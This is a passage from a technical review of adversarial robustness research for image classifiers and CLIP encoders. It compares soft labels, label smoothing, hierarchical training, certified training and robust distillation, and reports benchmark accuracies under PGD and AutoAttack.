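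Across 15 datasets, AGFT averaged 46.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 38.5% for TeCoA, and 61.4% clean accuracy, compared with 56.9%. The attack limit was only 1/255. On ImageNet, whose classes both methods train on, AGFT had higher accuracy under attack (45.0% compared with 41.3%) but lower clean accuracy (60.1% compared with 63.5%). AGFT's targets differ from TeCoA's in both softness and similarity, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain under attack.

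*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026), a second paper from the same group, used a stronger test with two AutoAttack methods and a limit of 2/255. AGFT still scored higher than TeCoA over 16 datasets, at 33.6% compared with 26.3%. The paper's new method, TRAG, reached 35.1%.

TRAG penalises the fine-tuned encoder when its output for an attacked picture drifts from the original encoder's output for the clean picture, with a larger penalty in directions that matter for meaning. To find these directions, TRAG measures how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in the encoding of each ImageNet class name. It then combines these measurements for each picture, giving more weight to the class names that match the picture best.

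The experiments include a shuffled control, in which the measurements for one class name are assigned to another:

| Guidance during fine-tuning | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal penalty in every direction | 58.7 | 34.4 |
| Original CLIP's class probabilities | 54.8 | 34.9 |
| TRAG, same weights for every picture | 58.9 | 34.7 |
| TRAG, shuffled between class names | 58.8 | 34.8 |
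| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 |

Matching the measurements to the right names adds only 0.3 points under attack, which could be chance variation between training runs. Penalising every direction equally comes within 0.7 points of the full method. Most of the gain over TeCoA therefore seems to come from keeping the encoder close to its original outputs. CLIP learned those outputs from captions, so they already contain class similarity, and staying close to them preserves it. The control shows that extra semantic guidance adds little to the class similarity CLIP already has.

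More detailed text also makes little difference. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) guides the fine-tuning with full captions instead of class names. In Cui and colleagues' tests of TRAG and competing methods, this method reached 29.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 29.3% for FARE, which uses no text in fine-tuning and only matches the original encoder's outputs.

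### Measuring the severity of mistakes

In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) measured how severe mistakes are under attack and called this measure the average mistake. They used pictures of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The distance between two species is 1 if they belong to the same genus, 2 for the same family and 6 if they share only a kingdom.

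They also built three attacks that use the tree, all based on PGD:

- The lower hierarchical attack (LHA) considers only wrong species within a chosen distance.
- The greater hierarchical attack (GHA) considers only wrong species at or beyond a chosen distance.
- The node-based attack (NHA) tries to change the group to which the network assigns the picture, such as its order or kingdom. It represents each group by the highest logit among its species.

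For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 31.4%, the results at a limit of 4/255 were:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Average mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong species | 12.3 | 3.20 |
| LHA, same genus only | 14.6 | 2.98 |
| GHA, sharing a kingdom at most | 18.4 | 3.33 |
| NHA, aimed at the kingdom | 23.1 | 3.36 |

An attack restricted to species of the same genus does nearly as much damage as one that covers all 1,009 wrong species. This supports the earlier argument that narrow gaps between similar classes are risky when the attacker will accept any error. Severe mistakes are harder to cause, even though this network was trained without information about the tree.

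### Learning the tree from the top down

CHAT, Jeanneret and colleagues' defence, uses the class hierarchy as a curriculum. The network first learns to separate the broadest groups, then moves down one level at a time until it reaches species. Each new group starts with a copy of its parent's last-layer weights. The network trains on adversarial examples throughout, with one-hot labels at every level.

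CHAT improved both accuracy and the average mistake at every limit:

| Limit | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Average mistake, clean | Average mistake, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Ordinary | 31.4 | 12.3 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 4/255 | CHAT | 32.8 | 13.4 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| 6/255 | Ordinary | 24.9 | 7.1 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 6/255 | CHAT | 27.2 | 8.3 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| 8/255 | Ordinary | 19.7 | 4.3 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
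| 8/255 | CHAT | 23.3 | 6.1 | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The gains from CHAT are small but consistent. With TRADES, it also raised accuracy under PGD from 11.1% to 13.2% at a limit of 4/255. Against a version of AutoAttack that includes the node-based attack, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 17.8% at the same limit.

CHAT reduces the severity of the mistakes the network makes without an attack, but has no consistent effect on the severity of those an attack causes. Jeanneret and colleagues attack only pictures that the network classifies correctly, so the average distance under PGD also includes pictures it got wrong without an attack. At 4/255, these make up 78% of the mistakes made by the network with ordinary training. When they are subtracted, the average distance at 4/255 is about 3.16 with ordinary training and 3.13 with CHAT. The averages are 3.44 and 3.33 at 6/255, and 3.45 and 3.49 at 8/255, with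 an uncertainty of about 0.05 from rounding.

The gain in accuracy may not depend on whether the tree groups similar classes either. Starting with a few broad groups could make adversarial training easier whatever the groups contain. Training with a random tree of the same shape would test this.

### Milder mistakes without fewer errors

Adversarial training can make a network's mistakes more severe. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) compared networks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They measured how often a wrong answer was at least in the right group. An adversarially trained network did considerably worse on this measure than an ordinary one, even on strongly attacked pictures.

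Part of this could be a selection effect. If an attack fools an ordinary network on nearly every picture, the network's mistakes include many easy pictures that were close to a similar class. A robust network still gets many of those right, so harder pictures make up more of its mistakes. Comparing the severity of mistakes on the same pictures would remove this effect.

Abreu and colleagues tried to make mistakes milder by changing the adversarial examples used in training. Their attack pushes each picture towards one of the five classes closest to its own in WordNet. With strong attacks, they also split the label evenly between the true class and the target, since a large change to the picture can make a ship visibly resemble an automobile. None of the networks trained only in this way made milder mistakes than the ordinary network.

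Adding 100 epochs of ordinary training at the end gave better results. The resulting network made the mildest mistakes of all the networks on strongly attacked pictures. It also made milder mistakes than the ordinary network on 15 of 19 kinds of severe blur, noise and other corruption. These results cover only how severe the mistakes were, not accuracy under attack, and ending with clean pictures may well remove some of the robustness gained earlier.

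### Guarantees that depend on class similarity

Certified training aims for a proof that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. One common method passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower bound on every logit gap. If $\underline{m}_j(x,\varepsilon)$ is the lower bound on the gap to wrong class $j$, the answer is certain to be correct when

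$$\underline{m}_j(x,\varepsilon) > 0 \quad\text{for every } j \neq y$$

*Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) reports that certified training at 8/255 raised a small network's clean error on CIFAR-10 from about 22% to 57.1%. Much of this error was confusion between similar classes. The certified network labelled 33.5% of dogs as cats, but only 7.5% as cars.

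Wang and colleagues therefore relax this requirement for similar classes. They group classes by the similarity of their weights in the last layer of an ordinary network, which splits CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles. They require a positive bound at a large limit for classes in different groups, but only at a smaller limit, or not at all, for classes in the same group.

One version trains a single network with a separate loss term for each demand. The other builds a decision tree of networks, in which the first separates animals from vehicles and later ones separate smaller groups. The results on CIFAR-10, with a guarantee at 8/255 only between animals and vehicles, were:

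| Method | Clean error (%) | Animal–vehicle error, clean (%) | Animal–vehicle error not ruled out at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same demand for all classes | 57.1 | 13.8 | 24.6 |
| Single network, relaxed demand | 43.7 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Tree, every network certified | 58.8 | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| Tree, only the first network certified | 26.2 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The relaxed tree makes less than half as many clean errors as the uniform method and gives a slightly better guarantee against severe mistakes. The gain in clean accuracy comes from not requiring certification within each group, since a tree in which every network is certified has an error of 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a relaxed tree reduced clean error from 69.0% to 42.7%.

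Requiring some robustness within the groups reduces that gain. When Wang and colleagues added a guarantee at 2/255 for groups of more than two similar classes, the CIFAR-10 tree's clean error rose from 26.2% to 36.8%. The last networks in the tree, which separate pairs such as automobile and truck, still had no guarantee.

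## Softened targets inside adversarial training

Adversarial training normally gives an attacked picture the same one-hot label as the original, even though the attack has weakened the evidence for that class. For example, the accurate label for a picture of a cat might be 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog before the attack, and 0.70 cat and 0.30 dog after it, but the training label is 1 and 0 in both cases. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) report in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* that two papers from 2022, *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as label noise. A network can fit noisy labels only by memorising individual pictures, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new pictures.

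Memorisation is a likely cause of robust overfitting. When Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, the best version saved during training was 48.8% accurate under AutoAttack, but the final version was only 43.2% accurate. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.8% over the same period. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 25.0% to 19.7%. Simply keeping the best saved version avoids this fall, so a new kind of label is useful only if it improves on that version, not just the final one.

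### The pictures that networks memorise

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* attributes much of the overfitting to the hardest training images, those a network misclassifies most often during training. It measures robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A3), a strong automated attack that serves a similar purpose to AutoAttack.

The hardest 5,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 show the memorisation. A network that trained on them classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network that trained on all the other pictures classified none of them correctly. Adversarial training on the hardest pictures also generalises poorly to new ones. Training on only the hardest 10,000 gave 8.7% accuracy on attacked test pictures, which is worse than guessing, compared with 39.6% for the easiest 10,000. Ordinary training on the same two sets gave similar clean accuracies,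 77.6% and 78.5%.

A two-class example shows why attacks make hard pictures harder. A picture's influence on training is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct class and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If an attack lowers every score by 1, an easy picture's influence rises from 0.007 to 0.018 as its score drops from 5 to 4, while a hard picture's rises from 0.27 to 0.50 as its score drops from 1 to 0. Attacks therefore shift training towards the pictures from which the network learns least.

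Removing the hardest 10,000 pictures raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Some of these pictures may be unusual or wrongly labelled. Replacing the labels of the hardest 5,000 with random ones reduced robust accuracy at the end of training by only 0.4 points, so the original labels of those 5,000 contributed almost nothing to robustness.

### Smoothing evenly or by difficulty

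Wu and colleagues cite *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) as evidence that mild uniform smoothing can improve adversarial training. In *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues tried a range of smoothing strengths with a larger network. The best strengths raised robust accuracy from 51.9% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100. The best smoothing factor on CIFAR-10 was 0.7, which is far from mild because it gives the correct class a target probability of only 0.37 and each of the others 0.07.

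Difficulty-proportional label smoothing, the method that *Regularizing Hard Examples* proposes, softens the labels of hard pictures more than those of easy ones. If $s$ is a picture's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_{\max}$ the share moved for the hardest picture, the label is

$$q_y = 1-\alpha_{\max}\,s, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha_{\max}\,s}{K-1}\;\text{ for each wrong class } j$$

A picture's difficulty depends on how often the network misclassified its unattacked version in the first 90 epochs. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.5, so the easiest picture keeps its one-hot label and the hardest gets 0.5 for the correct class and 0.056 for each of the other nine.

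The experiments compare this with uniform smoothing of about the same average strength. On CIFAR-10, the correct class gets 0.897 on average with the first method and 0.900 with the second. The accuracies (%) were:

| Labels | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, A3 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 87.19 | 51.80 | 62.88 | 27.36 |
| One-hot, hardest tenth removed | 86.44 | 52.56 | 62.28 | 28.05 |
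| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 63.02 | 27.67 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 | 62.95 | 29.33 |

Softening the labels of the right images raises robust accuracy by about two points on each dataset, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The softened labels contain no information about class similarity, because every wrong class gets the same share. The uniform smoothing in this comparison is much weaker than the strength Zhou and colleagues found best, so better tuning might reduce the difference.

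Softened labels can still cause gradient masking during adversarial training. On a dataset of house numbers, the network with difficulty-based labels scored 76.5% under PGD but 42.0% under A3. It still beat the network with one-hot labels, which scored 35.2% under A3, but testing with PGD alone would have made the improvement look more than three times as large.

### Labels from the network's own predictions

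Wu and colleagues' method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), takes its soft labels from a running average of the network in training. It therefore needs no separately trained teacher. It works as follows:

1. Keep a second copy of the network as the teacher. After each training step, set its weights $\theta_t$ to $0.995\,\theta_t + 0.005\,\theta_s$, where $\theta_s$ are the current weights of the network in training.
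2. Let the teacher classify the unattacked picture, with its logits divided by a temperature. This gives the probabilities $P$. On CIFAR-10 the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, so the labels become more specific as the teacher improves.
3. Mix these probabilities with the one-hot label: $q = \lambda_x P + (1-\lambda_x)\mathbf{1}_y$.
4. Use $q$ as the label both to generate the attack and to train on the attacked picture.

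The mixing weight starts from a general value $\lambda$, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, the method reduces the weight by the size of the error:

$$\lambda_x = \lambda - \big(\max_k P_k - P_y\big)$$

and sets it to 0 if the result is negative. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the teacher gives a picture of a cat 0.3 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.2 for truck. The weight falls to 0.6, and the label becomes (0.58, 0.30, 0.12). The correction always keeps the correct class on top. If the teacher's error is $\Delta$, the one-hot part adds at least $\Delta$ to the correct class, while the teacher's part puts the wrong class ahead by only $\lambda_x\Delta$.

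ADR improves the best saved version of the network and reduces overfitting in most cases. Wu and colleagues' accuracies under AutoAttack (%) were:

| Dataset and training | One-hot, best | ADR, best | One-hot, final | ADR, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 48.81 | 50.38 | 43.19 | 47.18 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10 | 51.02 | 48.17 | 50.40 |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry's method | 24.95 | 26.87 | 19.66 | 24.23 |
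| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71 | 26.42 | 23.78 | 25.15 |

Much of ADR's benefit overlaps with that of two other remedies for overfitting: weight averaging, which uses the averaged copy as the final classifier, and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, ADR alone raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 53.3%. The other two remedies together reached 55.0%, and adding ADR raised this only to 55.3% while lowering clean accuracy from 87.4% to 86.1%. On CIFAR-100, adding ADR to both still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and both remedies, adding ADR reduced robust accuracy from 51.3% to 50.6%.

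Several earlier methods also learn their soft labels. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling average a network's past predictions for each picture. *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (2021) combines distillation with weight averaging. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Regularizing Hard Examples*, these three methods reached 52.9%, 52.8% and 53.5% accuracy under A3, compared with 51.8% for one-hot labels and 54.0% for difficulty-based smoothing. According to *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method called self-guided refinement gradually improves the soft labels to stabilise training.

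### Labels from an ordinary teacher at low temperature

Low-temperature distillation takes its labels from a teacher that has had no adversarial training. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, divide this teacher's logits by a temperature $T$ to get a soft label $q^{(T)}$ for each unattacked picture $x$. The student's own temperature stays at 1 during training and use, which avoids the enlarged logits that defeated defensive distillation. The loss is

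$$L = -\sum_k q_k^{(T)} \log p_k(x) \;+\; \beta\, D\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big)$$

where $p$ is the student's prediction, $x'$ the attacked picture and $D$ a measure of the difference between two predictions. As in TRADES, the second term makes the student answer alike on both pictures, and $\beta$ is about 6. The soft label therefore affects attacked pictures only indirectly.

The temperature matters because an ordinary teacher is very confident. Suppose its logits for a picture are 12 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck. At temperature 1 the label is almost exactly one-hot. At temperature 5 it is (0.77, 0.16, 0.07), and at temperature 15 it is (0.49, 0.29, 0.22). Chen and Lee tried a range of temperatures on CIFAR-10:

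| Labels | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot (TRADES, published figure) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| $T$ = 1 | 84.51 | 54.38 |
| $T$ = 5 | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| $T$ = 10 | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| $T$ = 12 | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| $T$ = 15 | 94.72 | 0.00 |

The two-point gain over TRADES probably overstates the effect of the labels. Of the two points, 1.3 already appear with labels at temperature 1, and raising the temperature to 5 adds only 0.7. Chen and Lee note that typical CIFAR-10 networks give nearly one-hot outputs, so other differences in training could explain the 1.3 points. Zhou and colleagues got 54.0% when they retrained TRADES on the same architecture with one-hot labels.

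The collapse at temperature 15 is another case of gradient masking. Chen and Lee report that accuracy on attacked pictures was almost 100% during training, but AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The network had learned to defeat the attack used in training without becoming robust. Soft labels that are too close to uniform can therefore undo adversarial training.

The reported gains are larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, low-temperature labels with adversarial weight perturbation reached 31.1%, compared with 28.9% for the published network without them. On ImageNet, one architecture reached 42.1%, compared with 38.1% for its baseline. Both baselines come from other teams, so these comparisons have the same weakness.

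### Virtual classes and the number of attack targets

Zhou and colleagues soften the label without giving any probability to the real wrong classes. They add $V$ virtual classes, which correspond to no pictures, and move a share $\alpha$ of the probability to them:

$$q_y = 1-\alpha, \qquad q_j = 0 \;\text{ for real wrong classes}, \qquad q_v = \frac{\alpha}{V} \;\text{ for virtual classes}$$

At test time the network predicts the real class with the highest logit. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ten virtual classes and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, so the correct class gets a target of 0.10 and each virtual class gets 0.09.

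The gap formula gives an optimal logit gap of ln(0.10/0.09), or about 0.1, between the correct class and each virtual class. The optimal gap to each real wrong class is infinite, as with a one-hot label. The virtual classes limit the network's confidence, but the label doesn't pull the logits for dog and truck together on a picture of a cat. Although the label contains no similarity information, the network can therefore keep any that it learns by itself, which uniform smoothing tends to erase.

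These labels looked much better under standard AutoAttack than they really were. Its targeted attacks try nine wrong classes per picture, which normally covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10. With ten virtual classes there are 19 possible targets. The virtual classes have high logits, which makes them likely choices, but raising their logits further cannot change the network's answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all 19 targets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies (%) were:

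| Training method | One-hot | Virtual classes, 9 targets | Virtual classes, 19 targets | Gain with 9 targets | Gain with 19 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 51.88 | 54.72 | 53.16 | 2.84 | 1.28 |
| TRADES | 54.01 | 57.11 | 54.80 | 3.10 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.20 | 60.68 | 57.34 | 4.48 | 1.14 |
| Robust self-training | 59.57 | 62.24 | 59.94 | 2.67 | 0.37 |

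The extra targets removed 55% of the apparent gain with Mądry's method and 86% with robust self-training, which adds 500,000 unlabelled images. The one-hot networks' accuracy did not change. On CIFAR-100, the gain with Mądry's method shrank from 1.6 to 0.9 points.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this is not ordinary gradient masking, because the virtual classes compete with the correct class and attacks therefore need more computation. However, this offers little protection against an attacker who knows which outputs are virtual and could delete them before starting. The network's answers would stay the same, and every attempt would target a real class. AutoAttack's default number of targets is based on the assumption that every output is a possible answer, so a defence that changes the outputs needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

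With all 19 targets, virtual classes beat uniform smoothing by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 (53.2% compared with 52.8%) and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Differences of this size can arise by chance between training runs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*, 2026) trained the same one-hot baseline three times on CIFAR-10, using a smaller network, and report a spread of about 0.4 points around its mean of 46.7%.

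### Consistency and confidence targets

Wang and colleagues' own method adds a second, soft target to adversarial training. It makes two altered versions of a picture, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It then trains the network so that its output $f$ for a blend of the attacked versions matches the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked ones:

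$$f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big) \approx \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)$$

Both versions show the same object, unlike in mixup. The target is only as soft as the network's own outputs, and any class similarity in the target comes from those outputs.

The method also weakens the training attack on pictures near a decision boundary, defined as those whose predicted class can already be changed by an attack with a tenth of the usual limit. In a preliminary experiment, this had almost no effect on robustness and improved clean accuracy. The finding fits the evidence that hard pictures contribute little to robustness.

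Together, the two changes raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 46.7% to 47.9% and its clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7%. An earlier consistency method, which only makes the network's outputs agree on two attacked versions of the same image, reached 47.7% and 83.4%. The 0.2-point gain in robustness over that method is within the variation between runs.

Luo and colleagues go in the opposite direction and make the second target more confident. They start from an inverse adversarial example, a picture changed slightly to raise the network's confidence in the correct class. They found that this extra confidence often comes from the background. Their method therefore subtracts some of the background's contribution from the logits:

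$$z^{*} = z - w\,z_{\text{background}}$$

The weight $w$ is close to 1 when a separate estimator rates the background as misleading and close to 0 when it rates it as helpful. Besides minimising the usual adversarial training loss, the network learns to give the attacked picture probabilities close to the softmax of $z^{*}$.

On CIFAR-10 this reached 54.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for their previous method, which always subtracts the full background contribution. It also reduced the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 3.5 to 2.9 points. Adjusting $w$ for each picture worked better than using one value per class, which reached 53.7%. Better targets can therefore reduce robust overfitting without being softer, and information about individual pictures again seems to help.

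### Separating similarity from softness

Of the methods above, ADR provides the best test of whether class similarity helps, because Wu and colleagues also tried uniform labels in the same set-up. The table compares it with the two methods whose labels contain no class similarity. All figures are accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 (%), but the networks and attacks differ between rows:

| Proposed labels | One-hot | Uniform smoothing | Proposed labels' result |
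|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, with class similarity | 48.8 | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Virtual classes | 51.9 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 51.8 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

Uniform smoothing provides 1.0 of ADR's 1.6-point gain over one-hot labels, which leaves at most 0.6 for class similarity. Even that may be an overestimate, because ADR's 50.4% is the best of 36 combinations of temperature and mixing weight, while uniform smoothing's 49.8% is the best of only six settings, so ADR had more chances of a lucky result. At the two lowest mixing weights, 0.1 and 0.3, uniform smoothing did at least as well as ADR at every temperature.

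At a mixing weight of 0.7, ADR did better than uniform smoothing at every temperature, but uniform labels may have done worse only because they were too soft. At this weight, uniform smoothing gives the correct class a probability of 0.37, while the probability under ADR depends on the teacher's prediction. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.6, ADR gives it 0.72.

ADR's labels also vary in softness from picture to picture, since the teacher is less confident about hard pictures. This kind of variation alone gave smoothing by difficulty a two-point gain over uniform smoothing, so it could explain all of ADR's advantage. One could test this by keeping the correct class's probability in each ADR label and spreading the rest evenly over the wrong classes. If robust accuracy stayed the same, class similarity would not explain the advantage.

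Wu and colleagues also argue indirectly against uniform labels. They cite *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (2022), which found that randomly wrong labels harm robustness more than human annotators' mistakes do. This result may not carry over to smoothed labels, because it concerns training pictures with wrong labels, and a smoothed label still gives the correct class the highest probability.

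### The gains compared with the best networks

Better labels add one or two points of robust accuracy. The highest reliable figure for virtual classes is 59.9%, and Chen and Lee's best network reaches 58.2%. The leading CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.3%, about 15 points above the best in these studies. Chen and Lee ranked their result above every RobustBench entry in their comparison, which covered networks trained without extra data, so the leaderboard's top scores have risen a lot since then.

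Extra training data helped more than changing the labels in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. TRADES reached 54.0% with the standard training pictures, and robust self-training reached 59.6% with 500,000 more, despite using a smaller network. Adding virtual classes to robust self-training gained only 0.4 points. Soft labels and extra data may partly solve the same problem, since a network trained on more pictures has less need to memorise the hard ones.

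Soft labels also do little to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks score between 85.7% and 89.6% on unaltered images, at least ten points below the best ordinary classifier. Virtual classes change the networks' clean accuracy by less than one point.

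## Soft labels from a robust teacher

The teacher in defensive distillation was as easy to fool as any ordinary network. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained teacher instead. They first distilled only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. Under 20-step PGD, the student's accuracy was 0% with an ordinary teacher and 40.1% with an adversarially trained teacher, which itself scored 44.5%.

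PGD alone could not show that this robustness was real, since strongly smoothed networks also do well against it. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found that some robustness also transfers under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. They tested a few of their networks against all of AutoAttack.

However, the transfer was sensitive to the loss and the choice of teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the ordinary loss on one-hot labels a weight of just 5%, the accuracy of a smaller student, MobileNetV2, fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. With a larger and more robust teacher, which scored 56.6%, MobileNetV2 reached only 21.7%.

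### The teacher's label in adversarial training

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) therefore attacks the student during training and uses the teacher's output as the label. Let $q^{(T)}(x)$ be the teacher's probabilities for the clean picture at temperature $T$, $p^{(T)}$ the student's, and $x'$ the attacked picture. The loss is

$$L = \alpha T^2 D\big(q^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,p^{(T)}(x')\big) - (1-\alpha)\log p^{(T)}_y(x)$$

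where $D(q\|p) = \sum_k q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the part $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ depends on the student, so the first term amounts to adversarial training with a soft label. The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture, which Goldblum and colleagues usually left out by setting $\alpha$ to 1. The attack itself still uses the one-hot label.

The students were trained on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 30 and used at a temperature of 1, the same change that caused gradient masking in defensive distillation. But when distillation applies the same temperature to both models, the student learns to copy its teacher's logit gaps, which adversarial training keeps small. Increasing the attack on one student from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy only from 50.4% to 50.0%.

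That student was a MobileNetV2, and its teacher was a large network trained with TRADES. The same student network reached 46.9% after adversarial training without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised accuracy under PGD from 22.8% to 27.6%, close to the teacher's 28.4%.

RSLAD, short for robust soft label adversarial distillation, removes the one-hot label altogether. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, use the teacher's label for the clean picture, for the attacked picture and for the attack:

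$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(q(x)\|p(x)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(q(x)\|p(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(q(x)\|p(x')\big)$$

The temperature is 1 throughout. This attack searches for any departure from the teacher's label, even one where the student's answer is still correct. Suppose the teacher labels a picture of a cat (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and truck. A student that wrongly answers dog with (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.21, while one that correctly answers cat with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a divergence of 0.96. RSLAD therefore trains the student to stay about as unsure as its teacher everywhere within the limit.

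Part of RSLAD's gain over ARD comes from longer training. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, ARD reached 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. This rose to 49.7% when Zi and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs, as long as they trained RSLAD. Adding only RSLAD's attack gave 50.4%, adding only its training loss gave 49.9%, and adding both gave 51.5%.

### Results since RSLAD

Later methods have added about one point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, retrained the main ones with a common teacher. Their own method, CGARD, makes two altered versions of each picture. One attacks the student, and on the other the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the original. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs for both when it sees the attacked one. For a ResNet-18 student, the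 accuracies under AutoAttack (%) were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 45.8 | 48.0 | 24.7 |
| ARD | 49.2 | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| IAD | 49.1 | 50.1 | 26.8 |
| RSLAD | 51.5 | 51.5 | 28.0 |
| AdaAD | – | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| PeerAiD | – | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| CGARD | – | 52.5 | 28.5 |
| The teacher itself | 53.1 | 54.3 | 29.2 |

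CGARD scores 4.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 than the older form of adversarial training. But the teacher in these experiments was trained with a newer method, squeeze training, and a ResNet-18 trained that way without a teacher reached 50.0%. Compared with that ResNet-18, distillation with CGARD adds about 2.5 points and distillation with ARD adds nothing.

All these students score below their teacher, but switching to a stronger teacher often makes the student worse. This happens with networks listed on RobustBench that have over 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

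### Why a better teacher can give a worse student

Zi and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 with six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10, about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate. This explanation, a capacity gap between teacher and student, became the usual one.

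Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested it on a wider range of teachers from RobustBench. They call a teacher effective if its students, averaged over recent distillation methods, are more robust than a network trained by TRADES with no teacher. The table shows four teachers, named after the first author of the work each comes from, with a ResNet-18 student trained by RSLAD on CIFAR-10. The two numbers in each architecture's name are its depth and width:

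| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Student's late fall under PGD (points) | Attacks that transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (effective) | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9 | 52.2 | 0.2 | 98 |
| Rebuffi (effective) | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 0.2 | 68 |
| Bartoldson (ineffective) | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7 | 44.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Gowal (ineffective) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4 | 41.1 | 7.0 | 15 |

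The best student comes from the least robust teacher, Chen and Lee's low-temperature distillation network. That network was itself trained on soft labels, which may be why it makes a good teacher. Teacher size does not explain these results, because the smallest teacher has the worst student.

The ineffective teachers are very confident, even on pictures that fool the student. Lee and Chung measure confidence with entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, which is 0 for a one-hot label and 2.30 for an even split over ten classes. Students of low-entropy teachers show strong robust overfitting.

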